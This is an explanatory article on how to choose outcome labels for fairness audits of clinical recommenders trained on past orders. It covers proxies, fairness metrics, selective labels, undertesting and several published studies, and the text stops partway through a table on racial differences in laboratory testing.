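# Choosing the outcome for a fairness audit of clinical decision support when the only ground truth is past clinical decisions

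## What a clinical recommender learns from and what a fairness audit compares

Clinical decision support is software that helps clinicians choose what to do for a patient, such as which examination to order or which drug to prescribe. Some of this software learns from past hospital records which kinds of patients received which examination or treatment, and recommends accordingly for new patients. A fairness audit checks whether such a system treats groups of patients (women and men, say, or the young and the old) equitably. The auditor needs something to compare the recommendations with. Hospitals' most complete records tend to be of what their clinicians did, which may differ from what would have been best for the patient.

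*Towards Responsible Medical Diagnostics Recommendation Systems* (Schlör and Hotho, 2022) describes a hospital where this difficulty arises. Specialised departments such as radiology and the laboratory examine patients for the other departments. The hospital can perform and bill about 2,000 examinations, so a physician requesting one enters only a rough category such as "wrist X-ray". Because billing requires the exact procedure, medical assistants refine each request before passing it on. A recommender could suggest exact examinations to the assistants, or to the physicians, who would then make precise requests themselves.

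The developers would have two data sets of very different quality to learn from: records of the examinations performed and the physicians' original requests. The examination records are relatively clean because accounting has long required the hospital to document digitally every examination it performs and bills, and because several experts handle a case between request and examination and correct mistakes. However, many of these records have no link to the original request, which the physician may have placed by phone. The digital requests are mostly unstructured and give only a rough category of examination. Many also come from inexperienced physicians, whose choices an expert may later change.

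A billing record is "clean" here if it names the examination that took place, even if the physician chose the wrong one. A recommender will learn a wrong choice from such a record as readily as a right one. The missing link to the request makes this worse, because nobody can tell what the physician originally asked for or what the assistant changed. The billing data also leave out patients whom no physician sent for an examination.

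Schlör and Hotho cite a finding that, in medical matters, most of the public cares more about fair outcomes than about fair procedure. An auditor must therefore decide which outcome to compare. They argue that the recommended examination is unsuitable because children and elderly people need different examinations for good medical reasons. Past examinations are also unsuitable as a standard of correctness, because they may not have been the best choice for the patient and do not show whether the treatment that followed worked. Schlör and Hotho suggest borrowing cohort-based evaluation, which scores recommendations by how past patients fared, but add that even waiting time is hard to interpret in their setting because some groups have more urgent conditions than others. Their position paper states the auditor's problem well, but it reports no experiment and offers no evidence on how large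 the problem is or whether the cohort method would solve it.

### Decision, label, outcome and need

People who evaluate clinical software often use "ground truth" to mean quite different things. The example of an invented patient helps distinguish them.

A 70-year-old woman falls on her hand and comes to the hospital with a painful wrist. The physician requests a wrist X-ray, an assistant refines the request to a two-view X-ray of the left wrist, and radiology performs and bills it. The X-ray entry in the hospital's data is a recorded decision, which is what a clinician ordered, performed or prescribed. The radiologist sees no fracture and the woman goes home with a bandage, but three months later her grip is still too weak to open a jar. Her weak grip is an outcome, something that happened to her rather than something a clinician decided. So are the hours she spent waiting for the X-ray.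 If the bone had a fine crack that the X-ray missed and a CT scan would have found, then she needed the CT scan. Need is the degree to which a patient would benefit from an examination or treatment, whether or not anyone ordered it, and it isn't recorded anywhere in her file.

The label is the recorded value that developers train the model to predict or that an auditor scores it against, so the same patient can have different labels for different systems. For the hospital's recommender, the label is the recorded decision, which is the billing code for the two-view X-ray. For a model that predicts fractures, it would be the radiologist's finding, which is wrong in this case. For a model that predicts lasting disability, it might be the patient's grip strength at follow-up, if anyone measured it. A recommender that proposed the CT scan would have served her best, but an auditor who used the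 billing code as the label would count that proposal as an error.

Developers who cannot measure what they care about often train on a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, describe a well-known example in which a US program used health-care costs as a proxy for need when selecting patients for preventive care. Because Black patients had poorer access to care, they looked healthier by this measure than White patients with the same conditions, and the program selected too few of them.

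In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) put these distinctions into a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram separates the decision, the target the clinician has in mind (medical need, for example) and the proxy the model predicts instead. It also includes information that only the clinician had, such as a test result that came in during the visit. Because of such information, two patients who look identical in the data may have looked quite different to the clinician. The decision can also change both the target and the proxy. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may improve her health while raising her costs, and an auditor who uses costs to measure illness would then conclude that she was getting worse. Finally, the data contain an outcome only for the action the clinician took, so they don't show how the woman with the sore wrist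 would have fared after a CT scan.

Need is the hardest of the four quantities to define and measure. *Equity in health care utilization in Chile* adopts one popular definition, the care a person requires for the greatest possible health improvement within given resources, but still has to estimate need from age, sex, self-reported health problems and chronic conditions. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* counts at least five types of interpretation of need in health-care priority setting alone. According to *Medical need and health need* (2023), this vagueness is itself a fairness problem because it makes it easier for well-resourced groups to get their claims accepted as medical needs. An auditor cannot simply use the amount of care people receive as a substitute for need. *A synthesis of recent analyses of human resources for health requirements* reports that workforce planners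 sometimes treat need, demand and utilisation as interchangeable, but it also cites work that treats them as three distinct constructs, none of which measures another.

### Notation

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, offer a compact notation for records that depend on who got tested:

- *X* is the patient's recorded characteristics, such as age, symptoms and earlier diagnoses.
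- *A* is the patient's group, coded 0 or 1.
- *T* is the decision to test, 1 if the patient had the test and 0 if not.
- *Y* is the true condition, 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. The auditor does not observe it directly.
- *Ỹ* is the recorded label, 1 if the patient tested positive and 0 otherwise.

If the test is perfectly accurate, the label follows from the other two:

*Ỹ* = *T* × *Y*

For a tested patient the label equals the true condition. For an untested patient it is 0 whatever the condition, because many developers count people without a test result as negative. Chang and colleagues let the decision to test depend on both *A* and *X*, and they assume that *X* contains every direct cause of *Y*. That assumption is a strong one in a hospital, where a clinician sees a good deal that never reaches the database. (Readers who turn to Guerdan and colleagues should note that they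 use plain *Y* for the recorded proxy and *Y*\* for the unobserved target.)

The hospital that Schlör and Hotho describe is a more extreme case. The recommender would learn from examinations performed, so its label is *T* itself and *Y* is not used.

### Comparing two groups

Let *R* be 1 if the system recommends the examination and 0 if it does not. Suppose, unrealistically, that an auditor knows the true condition of 100 patients in each group. The counts are invented.

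| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Has the condition, system recommends examination | 36 | 18 |
| Has the condition, system does not recommend it | 4 | 2 |
| Does not have it, system recommends examination | 12 | 16 |
| Does not have it, system does not recommend it | 48 | 64 |
| All patients | 100 | 100 |

Recommendation rates are equal when P(*R* = 1) is the same in both groups, a condition called statistical or demographic parity. The rates differ here, since the system recommends the examination to 48 patients in group 0 and 34 in group 1.

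Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who get the recommendation, P(*R* = 1 | *Y* = 1), where the bar means "among patients with". It is 36 of 40 in group 0 and 18 of 20 in group 1, or 90% in both, so the system has equal sensitivity ("equal opportunity"). Equal error rates ("equalised odds") is a stricter standard that also requires equal false positive rates, P(*R* = 1 | *Y* = 0). The system meets this standard too, with false positive rates of 12 of 60 in group 0 and 16 of 80 in group 1, or 20% in both.

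Positive predictive value starts from the recommendation instead: of the patients for whom the system recommends the examination, how many have the condition? In group 0 the answer is 36 of 48, or 75%. In group 1 it is 18 of 34, or 53%, so a clinician who follows the system there will examine almost one healthy person for every sick one. Equal predictive value fails. (A full comparison would include the negative predictive value, the share of patients without a recommendation who are in fact free of the condition.)

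No programming error is behind this mixed result. The condition is twice as common in group 0, and predictive value depends on prevalence:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With sensitivity fixed at 90% and the false positive rate at 20%, a fall in prevalence from 40% to 20% lowers the positive predictive value from 75% to 53%. When prevalence differs between groups, an auditor therefore has to choose between equal error rates and equal predictive values, unless the system makes no mistakes. Chakradeo and colleagues say researchers usually call such conflicts the impossibility theorem.

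Calibration applies to systems that output a probability rather than a yes or no. If a model gives a set of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them should turn out to have the condition. Fairness requires this to hold within each group. Chakradeo and colleagues report that the Framingham Offspring Risk Score for type 2 diabetes failed this test because it was more likely to underestimate risk in Black people and to overestimate it in White people.

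The names of these measures are unreliable, so it is safer to check which quantities an author compared. In a worked example in their careful review, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) called equal false positive rates "predictive parity", a term that normally refers to predictive values. The journal version uses "predictive equality" instead.

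### Which comparisons need a label

In this example, the auditor can calculate only the recommendation rates without *Y*. Every other measure requires substituting a recorded label for *Y*, and the result's meaning depends on which label the auditor chooses. If the auditor substitutes *T*, "sensitivity" becomes the share of previously examined patients for whom the system also recommends the examination. A figure of 90% in both groups would then mean that the system reproduces past practice equally closely for both, including whatever was unfair in it.

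The journal version of that review, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026), classifies fairness metrics by this criterion. The reviewers screened 820 records and extracted 63 metrics from 42 studies. Fifteen of the metrics, including equal recommendation rates and equal mean scores, need no outcome label. The other 48 need one, and they include every measure of sensitivity, error rates, predictive value and calibration. Only 19 of the 63 originated in health care. Developers of clinical models seem to make little use of fairness metrics. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) covered 45 high-impact papers on cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found none that evaluated one.

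Matos and colleagues say the choice between label-based and label-free metrics depends on whether the auditor accepts the status quo in the labels. They consider label-based metrics justified for prostate biopsy, because a biopsy reliably establishes whether a man has aggressive cancer, though they caution that even there the comparison can overlook unequal access to follow-up testing. Where labels may carry past inequities, such as poorer access to care, they consider label-free metrics more appropriate. Their example is the program that used costs as a proxy, whose bias they say a label-free metric might have exposed before deployment. That seems plausible, but a gap in selection rates would have shown the developers only that the groups differed, not whether a difference in illness explained the gap.

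The main weakness of the label-free metrics is that a perfect system can fail them. Applied to the patients in the table, it would recommend the examination to 40 people in group 0 and 20 in group 1, and so fail the test of equal recommendation rates. Schlör and Hotho made the same point with children and the elderly. A partial remedy is conditional statistical parity, which compares recommendation rates only among patients who are alike on some legitimate factor, such as their other illnesses. Matos and colleagues recommend it where that factor does not interact with group membership. The 2025 preprint adds the condition that no true differences between the groups remain after the adjustment, which an auditor who does not observe *Y* will struggle to verify.

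Almost none of the 63 metrics concern what happens to patients afterwards. The only one that Matos and colleagues class as a measure of clinical utility is subgroup net benefit, which builds on this formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

The weight *w* is the odds at the risk threshold for acting. A clinician who examines anyone with a risk of 20% or more accepts four unnecessary examinations for each case found, so *w* is 0.25. With the invented counts, the formula gives 0.33 for group 0 and 0.14 for group 1, and much of the gap reflects the lower prevalence in group 1. The formula values correct and incorrect recommendations, but it still requires *Y* and doesn't measure whether patients got better. The reviewers also left out causal definitions of fairness, which require predicting what would have happened under different circumstances.

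Even when the label is good, a model can perform equally well across groups on that label and still lead to unequal outcomes for patients. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish children under two and recommends a catheter sample at a risk of 2% or more. Its developers had removed race as an input and added the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. The revision brought the sensitivities for Black and nonblack children significantly closer together (p < 0.0001). Anderson and colleagues then modelled the consequences of each recommendation, including antibiotics, resistant infections and missed cases, and computed the expected utility for each group. The gap in expected utility went from −0.0151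 to −0.0068, which was not a statistically significant change (p = 0.44).

They conclude that the fairer predictions did not make outcomes fairer. Their results support only a weaker claim, because the estimated gap shrank by more than half and their breakdown of changed recommendations covers only 292 children, so they may have missed a real improvement. They also calculated utilities from estimated dollar costs along each branch of a decision tree, not from how the children actually fared.

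## Testing whether the label only records past practice

UTICalc predicts a disease, but a system that recommends orders usually uses past orders as its label. Before comparing groups, an auditor should therefore find out what besides medical judgement influenced those orders.

### What a model learns from orders

To train such a model, developers cut each patient's record at some moment and turn everything before it into the characteristics *X*. They then list what clinicians ordered over the next day, say, and give every possible order a 1 or a 0. The training procedure adjusts the model until it assigns high probabilities to the orders that followed and low ones to the rest. For each order, the model ends up estimating

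P(*T* = 1 | *X*)

which is the probability that clinicians placed that order for patients with such a record. Training takes no account of the clinician's reasons, so anything that influenced orders and left a trace in *X* will improve the model's predictions.

Much of what the model learns from past decisions is medical judgement. Clinicians who suspect a heart attack order troponin, a blood test for heart damage, and the model learns to suggest troponin for chest pain. But habit is just as useful for prediction. *Feature importance analysis for patient management decisions* (Valko and Hauskrecht, 2026) examined 335 laboratory order decisions and 407 medication decisions in the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients. Simple features, such as the last value of one test or the time since a certain test, often predicted these decisions well. Repeating a test because a day has passed may be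 good monitoring or mere routine, and the model cannot distinguish the two.

Local rules leave traces too. Houston Methodist's *Hospital-Acquired Pneumonia* (2026) is an order template that offers continuous heart monitoring with a preset limit of 48 hours. A model trained on orders from that template would learn to recommend 48 hours, and a hospital with a different template would teach it something else. Hospitals also differ in how much they test. The Hospitalist summarises an analysis of Texas discharge records in which teaching hospitals ordered 3.6 more laboratory tests per day for pneumonia than other hospitals did, after adjustment for severity, length of stay and demographics. (The analysis did not account for other diagnoses that may have prompted some of those tests.)

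Billing determines which decisions can become labels at all, because a physician's decision to wait and see leaves no code behind.

Unequal treatment also enters the model through the label. If clinicians order a scan less often for one group than for others with the same level of need, that lower rate becomes part of what the model estimates. Removing group membership *A* from the inputs helps only partly, because insurance, address and earlier use of care can reveal much of the same information.

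### A perfect copy of unequal care

Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups need a scan. Clinicians ordered one for 90 of those in group 0 and 60 of those in group 1, and a recommender reproduces all of those decisions.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need the scan | 100 | 100 |
| Clinicians ordered it | 90 | 60 |
| System recommends it | 90 | 60 |
| Agreement with recorded decisions | 100% | 100% |
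| Patients in need whom the system misses | 10 | 40 |

An agreement audit counts a recommendation as correct when it matches the recorded decision. This system therefore gets a perfect score in both groups, even though it misses four times as many patients in group 1 as in the other.

The audit would also misjudge a system that recommended the scan to all 200 patients. That system would serve everyone, but it would agree with the records for 90% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. The auditor would report that it performs far worse for group 1, and a developer who closed the gap by fitting the records more closely would restore the undertesting. Comparing recommendation rates (90% against 60%) would reveal the problem with a system that copies the records, but only because the example assumes that both groups need the scan equally.

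Real models rarely reproduce past decisions exactly. If the records contain nothing useful about these patients except their group, the best prediction is a 0.9 probability of a scan for everyone in group 0 and 0.6 for everyone in group 1. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated against the recorded decisions. If the software recommends a scan whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, all 200 patients get the recommendation and the inequality disappears. With a threshold of 0.7, everyone in group 0 gets it and nobody in group 1 does. An auditor should therefore test the recommendations at the threshold the hospital will use.

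### Order recommenders and how their developers scored them

Researchers at Stanford built an early order recommender, OrderRex, modeled on the way online shops show what other customers also bought. According to Atlas of Science's *OrderRex*, it also used data from a patient's first day in hospital to predict which patients would die within 30 days or need life support within a week, with better than 84% accuracy. The key concern in that summary is whether common practice is ideal practice.

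The group's later work used precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), with the clinicians' actual orders as the label. The usual comparison is with order sets, the templates that hospital committees write for situations such as admission for pneumonia. In *Predicting inpatient clinical order patterns with probabilistic topic models*, the recommender reached 24% precision and 47% recall, compared with 16% and 35% for order sets.

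In *ClinicNet*, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on the records of 57,624 Stanford inpatients from 2008 to 2014. Each time a new item entered a patient's record, the network predicted which of 1,639 orders clinicians would place within 24 hours. The researchers trained it on entries from before 2011 and tested it on entries from after 2011. When a clinician had used an order set, the network reached a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.47. The order sets had almost the same recall (0.46) but a precision of only 0.15.

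About two thirds of ClinicNet's suggestions did not match what the clinician did next. Many of these were probably bad, but some may have been examinations the clinician overlooked, and the score counts both as errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that physicians make mistakes and that their decisions are not a true gold standard. They considered having experts vet the decisions, or taking patients' outcomes into account, but judged this largely infeasible for so much data.

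Two of their design choices matter for fairness. They gave the network each patient's race and sex, so it could directly learn differences in ordering between these groups, but they did not break down their main results by either. They also dropped orders that occurred fewer than 256 times, which could remove an examination that matters mainly to a small group.

A more recent example dates from June 2026, when Zhang, Ling and colleagues, in *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, published models trained on 13,115 adult visits from a national US survey. Their label is 1 if staff ordered at least one of 20 common laboratory tests or panels and 0 if they ordered none. A model with access to vital signs, medical history and the patient's stated complaint reached an AUC of 0.83. (AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is here the probability that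 the model ranks a random tested visit above a random untested one, so 0.5 is chance.)

Zhang and colleagues state that the label captures whether testing occurred but not whether it was clinically appropriate. The label could help a hospital estimate how much laboratory work to expect from waiting patients, but it cannot show which of the 7,784 tested visits and 5,331 untested visits needed a test. The researchers nevertheless conclude that their findings support tools for reducing unnecessary testing. That does not follow, because a model trained on orders that include unnecessary ones will learn to predict those too.

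In their data, staff ordered tests in 62% of visits by White patients and 55% of visits by Black patients, and in 72% of visits by Medicare patients and 49% of visits by uninsured patients. Age probably explains some of the insurance gap, since Medicare mainly insures people over 65 and older patients had more tests. An auditor can't tell from the label alone whether the remaining differences reflect different illnesses, undertesting of the uninsured or overtesting of everyone else.

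Developers of language-model systems still use recorded or reference orders in much the same way. *CAREAgent* (Hou, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a patient's record, consults clinical software tools and writes complete orders, including dose and frequency. During training, a language model judged the system's reasoning and orders, but for the final test the researchers compared its output with reference orders they obtained by relabelling existing treatment data. Precision was 27%, 23% and 33% on the three test sets, and recall was 52%, 40% and 40%.

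*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) compares the laboratory tests that a diagnostic agent orders with those in hospital records. Its researchers merged equivalent codes so that coding differences would not count as disagreement, and they also scored whether the agent followed the same sequence of investigations as the reference. An agent that reached the right diagnosis with fewer tests, or in a better sequence, would lose points on these measures.

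### Clinicians' decisions among the inputs

A system that predicts an outcome such as death has a much sounder label, but clinicians' decisions can still enter through the inputs. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how well a model could predict from little more than those decisions. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals and gave the model only demographic and administrative details and a list of first-day hospital charges. Such a list shows that someone ordered a troponin test but not the result. They compared the AUCs with the best published results from models that had full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

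| Predicted outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model with this level of accuracy may only be quantifying what clinicians already suspect, and that developers should beat these figures before claiming that a model can guide individual decisions. The comparison is rough, because the full-record results came from two hospitals with different patients. For deaths, the two kinds of model are also not very close, since the charges model ranks 11% of pairs wrongly, about twice the benchmark's 5%. The study shows that clinicians' actions are enough for a good prediction, but it doesn't prove that the full-record models relied on them.

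A fairness auditor therefore has reason to inspect the inputs as well as the label. If clinicians are slower to suspect heart attacks in women, fewer women will have a charge for a troponin test on the first day, and a model that relies on such charges may rate their risk too low. A model can also rate risk too high. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a clinician who orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal, but the model still rates the patient as high-risk because the test was ordered.

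### Learning from better clinicians

If some clinicians decide better than others, developers could train only on the better clinicians' orders. Stanford researchers tried this in 2018 with records from 2010 to 2013. For each of 1,822 clinicians, they compared patients' 30-day mortality with the expected rate, and they identified 397 clinicians with unusually low patient mortality and 110 with unusually high patient mortality. After matching similar patients, they had three cohorts: 1,046 patients of low-mortality clinicians, 1,046 of high-mortality clinicians and 5,230 drawn from all clinicians. They trained a recommender on each cohort and compared its order lists for six common admission diagnoses with reference lists drawn from practice guidelines.

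The crowd's lists matched the guideline references best, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the low-mortality clinicians' lists and 0.65 to 0.77 for the hospital's own order sets. The ranking was the same when the researchers scored the lists against the orders for patients who had survived better than expected (average AUCs of 0.91, 0.87 and 0.78).

This doesn't establish that the average clinician orders better than the low-mortality ones. The crowd model was trained on five times as many patients, and the researchers describe a trade-off between the quality and quantity of data. Mortality is also an imprecise way to rank clinicians when several treat the same inpatient. More importantly for fairness, selecting clinicians cannot remove an inequality they all share. Low-mortality clinicians could still order too few scans for group 1, especially if the condition they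 miss rarely kills within 30 days. The guideline lists wouldn't reveal this either, because a list of suitable orders for pneumonia doesn't show which patients with pneumonia received them.

*Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018) makes a similar comparison between services that include trainees and those staffed only by fully qualified physicians. The order patterns varied somewhat, but the top results were similar and agreed with guideline references. The Texas figures are compatible with this, because two hospitals can agree on which tests matter most for pneumonia and still differ in how often they repeat them.

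### Guidelines and expert panels as labels

An auditor can use guidelines as the label itself, as well as to check a finished model, so that the label doesn't depend on local habit, which can differ considerably from good care. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman, 2024) reports a randomised trial in 59 hospitals. Clinicians often start pneumonia patients on broad antibiotics because they fear resistant bacteria, but Gohil and colleagues note that standard drugs are safe for most of these patients. In the trial, the ordering software estimated each patient's risk of a resistant infection and recommended standard drugs when the risk was low. Clinicians then prescribed significantly fewer broad antibiotics. An agreement audit that used the earlier prescriptions as its label would have counted many of the software's recommendations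 as errors.

Someone has to manually turn each guideline into a list that software can check. The Stanford researchers did this for six diagnoses, whereas ClinicNet covers 1,639 orders. The lists also need updating as medicine changes. Guidelines tend to address one condition at a time, which leaves gaps for patients with several, and advice to "consider" a scan doesn't translate into a 1 or a 0. Whether a patient appears to meet a guideline's criteria also depends on what staff recorded, so if they documented fewer symptoms for group 1, fewer people in that group will appear to qualify.

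An expert panel can judge cases that no guideline covers. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 cases to clinical AI systems in stages, so each system decided on tests and treatments with only the evidence available at that point. Specialists wrote scoring rules for each disease. For a sample of cases, three annotators with clinical backgrounds independently rated every decision for validity (0 to 2) and potential harm (0 to 3), and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. In a group of cardiology patients, 55% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. Comparing only the final diagnoses would have missed these decisions.

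Such panels are expensive, so a language model rated the full set of decisions, and the physicians' ratings of the sample were used to correct its rates. The language model's ratings differed most from the clinicians' on potential harm, which is the judgment an auditor would most like to delegate. The raters also knew each patient's final diagnosis, which invites hindsight bias, and Chen and colleagues had to instruct the language model to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. Because that diagnosis came from the patient's record, the panel could also miss a condition that the original clinicians never discovered. The harm ratings concern foreseeable consequences, which may differ from what happened to patients.

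A survey is cheaper if the auditor wants to test a single label. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who were asked when they would treat the patients described in short case histories. Their answers diverged from the onset times given by a standard definition of sepsis, which many models use as labels. But a panel or survey can only replace local habits with those of its members. An auditor could look for shared bias by giving different members the same case with only the patient's group changed.

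### Checks on an existing system

Hospitals can also audit a purchased system on their own historical records. Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2020), in *FairLens*, propose a method that divides patients by age, ethnicity, gender and insurance, scores the system in each group and ranks the groups. For a group that ranks badly, the auditor compares the diagnosis codes that the system predicts with those in the records:

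misdiagnosis score = relative frequency of the code in the predictions − relative frequency in the records

The method then identifies the parts of patients' histories that drove the errors. Panigutti and colleagues used records from a Boston hospital to demonstrate it on Doctor AI, which predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. Of 432 groups, the one whose predictions matched the records worst was a group of 16 Black men aged 15 to 25 with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The model predicted mood disorders too often for them (a score of 0.278) and schizophrenia too rarely (−0.082).

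The group had only sixteen patients, and Panigutti and colleagues found that scores varied most among small groups. The result is still a useful lead, but its meaning depends on the billing codes. FairLens treats these codes as ground truth, although the researchers acknowledge that codes can misrepresent a patient's illness. If clinicians had diagnosed schizophrenia too readily in these young men, the model's departure from the records might be an improvement, and FairLens would still rank it as the worst failure. FairLens can detect that a system fits some of a hospital's patients badly, which is valuable when the developers trained it elsewhere, but not an inequality that the system shares with the records. The perfect copy in the scan example would therefore pass.

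Several further checks can reveal how much past practice the label and inputs contain:

1. Trace the label back to the people who produced it. A label that depends on someone deciding to act is a recorded decision, whatever the developers call it.
2. Try to predict the label from facts that should have little to do with need, such as the ward, the insurer or the time since the last test. If they still predict orders among patients with similar symptoms, the label probably contains habit or unequal access.
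3. Train a simple model on clinicians' actions alone and compare the system with it. *Behind the paper*, a commentary by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, recommends physician behaviour as a baseline in this way. The auditor should make the comparison within each group, because a system may improve on clinicians' suspicions for one group and merely repeat them for another.
4. Remove everything that staff recorded after they began to act. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested sepsis models this way. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the findings suggest that one widely used model was responding to whether patients had received tests or treatments, by which time clinicians already suspected sepsis.
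5. Have experts review a sample of cases from each group, including cases where the system and the clinician agreed. Auditors will be tempted to review only the disagreements, but in the scan example there are none, and all 50 missed patients are among the agreements.
6. Repeat the audit at another hospital, but interpret the result cautiously. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, construct an example in which the outcomes of patients with identical model inputs differ by 9.6 percentage points between hospitals, although the disease works the same way at both. The gap arises because the hospitals treat different mixes of patients and the inputs describe their condition incompletely. Matching results wouldn't settle the matter either, since both hospitals may have the same habits.

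Shahin and colleagues also prove that if the decision to order a test depends on the quantity it measures, no analysis of one hospital's records alone can fully separate the information in the result from the information in the decision to order, because untested patients have no results. To avoid this problem, they point to tests that a hospital performs on every patient. Where such a test exists, an auditor can compare its results between groups without considering whom the clinicians chose to test.

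## Accounting for patients who were never examined

Clinicians usually order a test only when they suspect something, so results exist only for the patients they chose to test. Researchers call such results selective labels. A positive blood culture describes the patient's body, but using it as the outcome still makes the audit depend on clinicians' choices, because a patient has a culture result only if someone ordered the culture.

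Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer note in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) that diagnostic researchers have long known a closely related problem as verification bias. If only patients with a suspicious result on the first test get the definitive one, nobody learns how many cases the first test missed.

Many developers count untested patients as negative, as in the formula *Ỹ* = *T* × *Y*, because dropping them may leave only a small part of the data. Using an existing definition of sepsis can have the same effect, because several rely on a blood culture, and a patient without one counts as negative whatever her condition.

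### How missing tests distort an audit

Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease. Clinicians tested 80 of these patients in group 0 and 50 in group 1. A model flags 80% of the diseased patients in each group, whether or not anyone tested them, and never flags a healthy person. The auditor counts untested patients as negative.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
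| Tested, so recorded as positive | 80 | 50 |
| Flagged by the model | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged and recorded as positive | 64 | 40 |
| Flagged but untested, so recorded as negative | 16 | 40 |
| Recorded positive predictive value | 80% | 50% |
| True positive predictive value | 100% | 100% |

The model treats the two groups alike, and every patient it flags is sick. But the auditor would report that half of its alarms in group 1 are false, compared with a fifth in group 0. A developer who responded by making the model flag fewer patients in group 1 would leave more sick people in that group untested.

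Recorded sensitivity is correct in this example, but only because the model's flags are unrelated to who was tested. The auditor would find that the model flagged 64 of 80 known cases in group 0 and 40 of 50 in group 1, or 80% in both. A model that flagged exactly the patients clinicians had tested would score 100% on both measures in both groups, like the perfect copy in the scan example, but would find only 80% of all cases in group 0 and 50% in group 1.

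More data of the same sort won't expose the error. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) point out in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that systematic label errors are undetectable when the test data contain them too.

### Disparate censorship and undertesting

Chang and colleagues use the term disparate censorship for any difference between two groups' testing rates:

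P(*T* = 1 | *A* = 0) ≠ P(*T* = 1 | *A* = 1)

Such a difference may be justified if one group is sicker. Undertesting is a comparison at equal risk. Let *r* be the probability that a patient with given characteristics has the condition. Clinicians undertest group 1 relative to group 0 if

∫ max(0, P(*T* = 1 | *r*, *A* = 0) − P(*T* = 1 | *r*, *A* = 1)) d*r* > 0

The integral adds up the gaps in testing only at the levels of risk where group 0 gets more tests. By this definition, clinicians can undertest each group relative to the other at different levels of risk.

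Equal testing rates don't rule out undertesting. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients in group 0 and 60 of 100 in group 1 are at high risk, and that clinicians test only 30 patients in each group, all of them at high risk. Both testing rates are 30%, but half of the high-risk patients in group 1 are not tested.

Chang and colleagues then asked when a model trained on these labels would rank patients less accurately in one group than in the other. In three settings, they compared the AUC within each group and checked how often the model ranks a sick patient from one group above a healthy patient from the other.

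In the first scenario, both groups have the same mix of characteristics, and the same characteristics carry the same risk. Even if clinicians undertest one group, the model performs equally well in both because it cannot distinguish them and so makes the same errors in each.

In the second scenario, patients with the same characteristics still have the same risk in both groups, but one group has more high-risk patients. An AUC gap appears when clinicians undertest this higher-risk group and so miss cases. In simulations, the gap grew as clinicians raised the risk threshold for testing that group. When they undertested the lower-risk group instead, the gap was at most 0.01 because that group had fewer cases to miss.

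In the third setting, the same characteristics carry different risks between groups, as when a heart attack causes different symptoms in women and men. A gap can appear if clinicians judge women by the symptoms typical of men, but not if they weigh each group's symptoms correctly and only set the threshold for testing too high. In the simulations, clinicians used one risk pattern for both groups, and the gap widened as the groups' true patterns diverged.

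Even when there is no gap, the software can fail to recommend tests for sick patients. The proofs assume that the recorded characteristics separate sick and healthy patients perfectly, and that clinicians test everyone above some level of risk plus a small random share of the rest. If that share is 5%, a sick patient below the clinicians' threshold has a 5% chance of a positive label, and a healthy patient has none. A model can learn this difference and rank every sick patient above every healthy one, which gives a perfect AUC. But software that recommends a test only when the score exceeds 50% would recommend none for sick patients below the clinicians' threshold, and there would be more of these patients in whichever group faced the higher threshold.

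### Evidence of unequal testing

Members of the same Michigan team later measured how much testing differs in practice. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) used emergency visits at one teaching hospital in Boston and one in Ann Arbor. They paired each Black patient's visit with a visit by a white patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score, and left out unmatched visits. This left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor. The table shows the white patients' testing rate minus the Black patients' rate, in percentage points.

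| Test | Boston | Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 | 1.9 |
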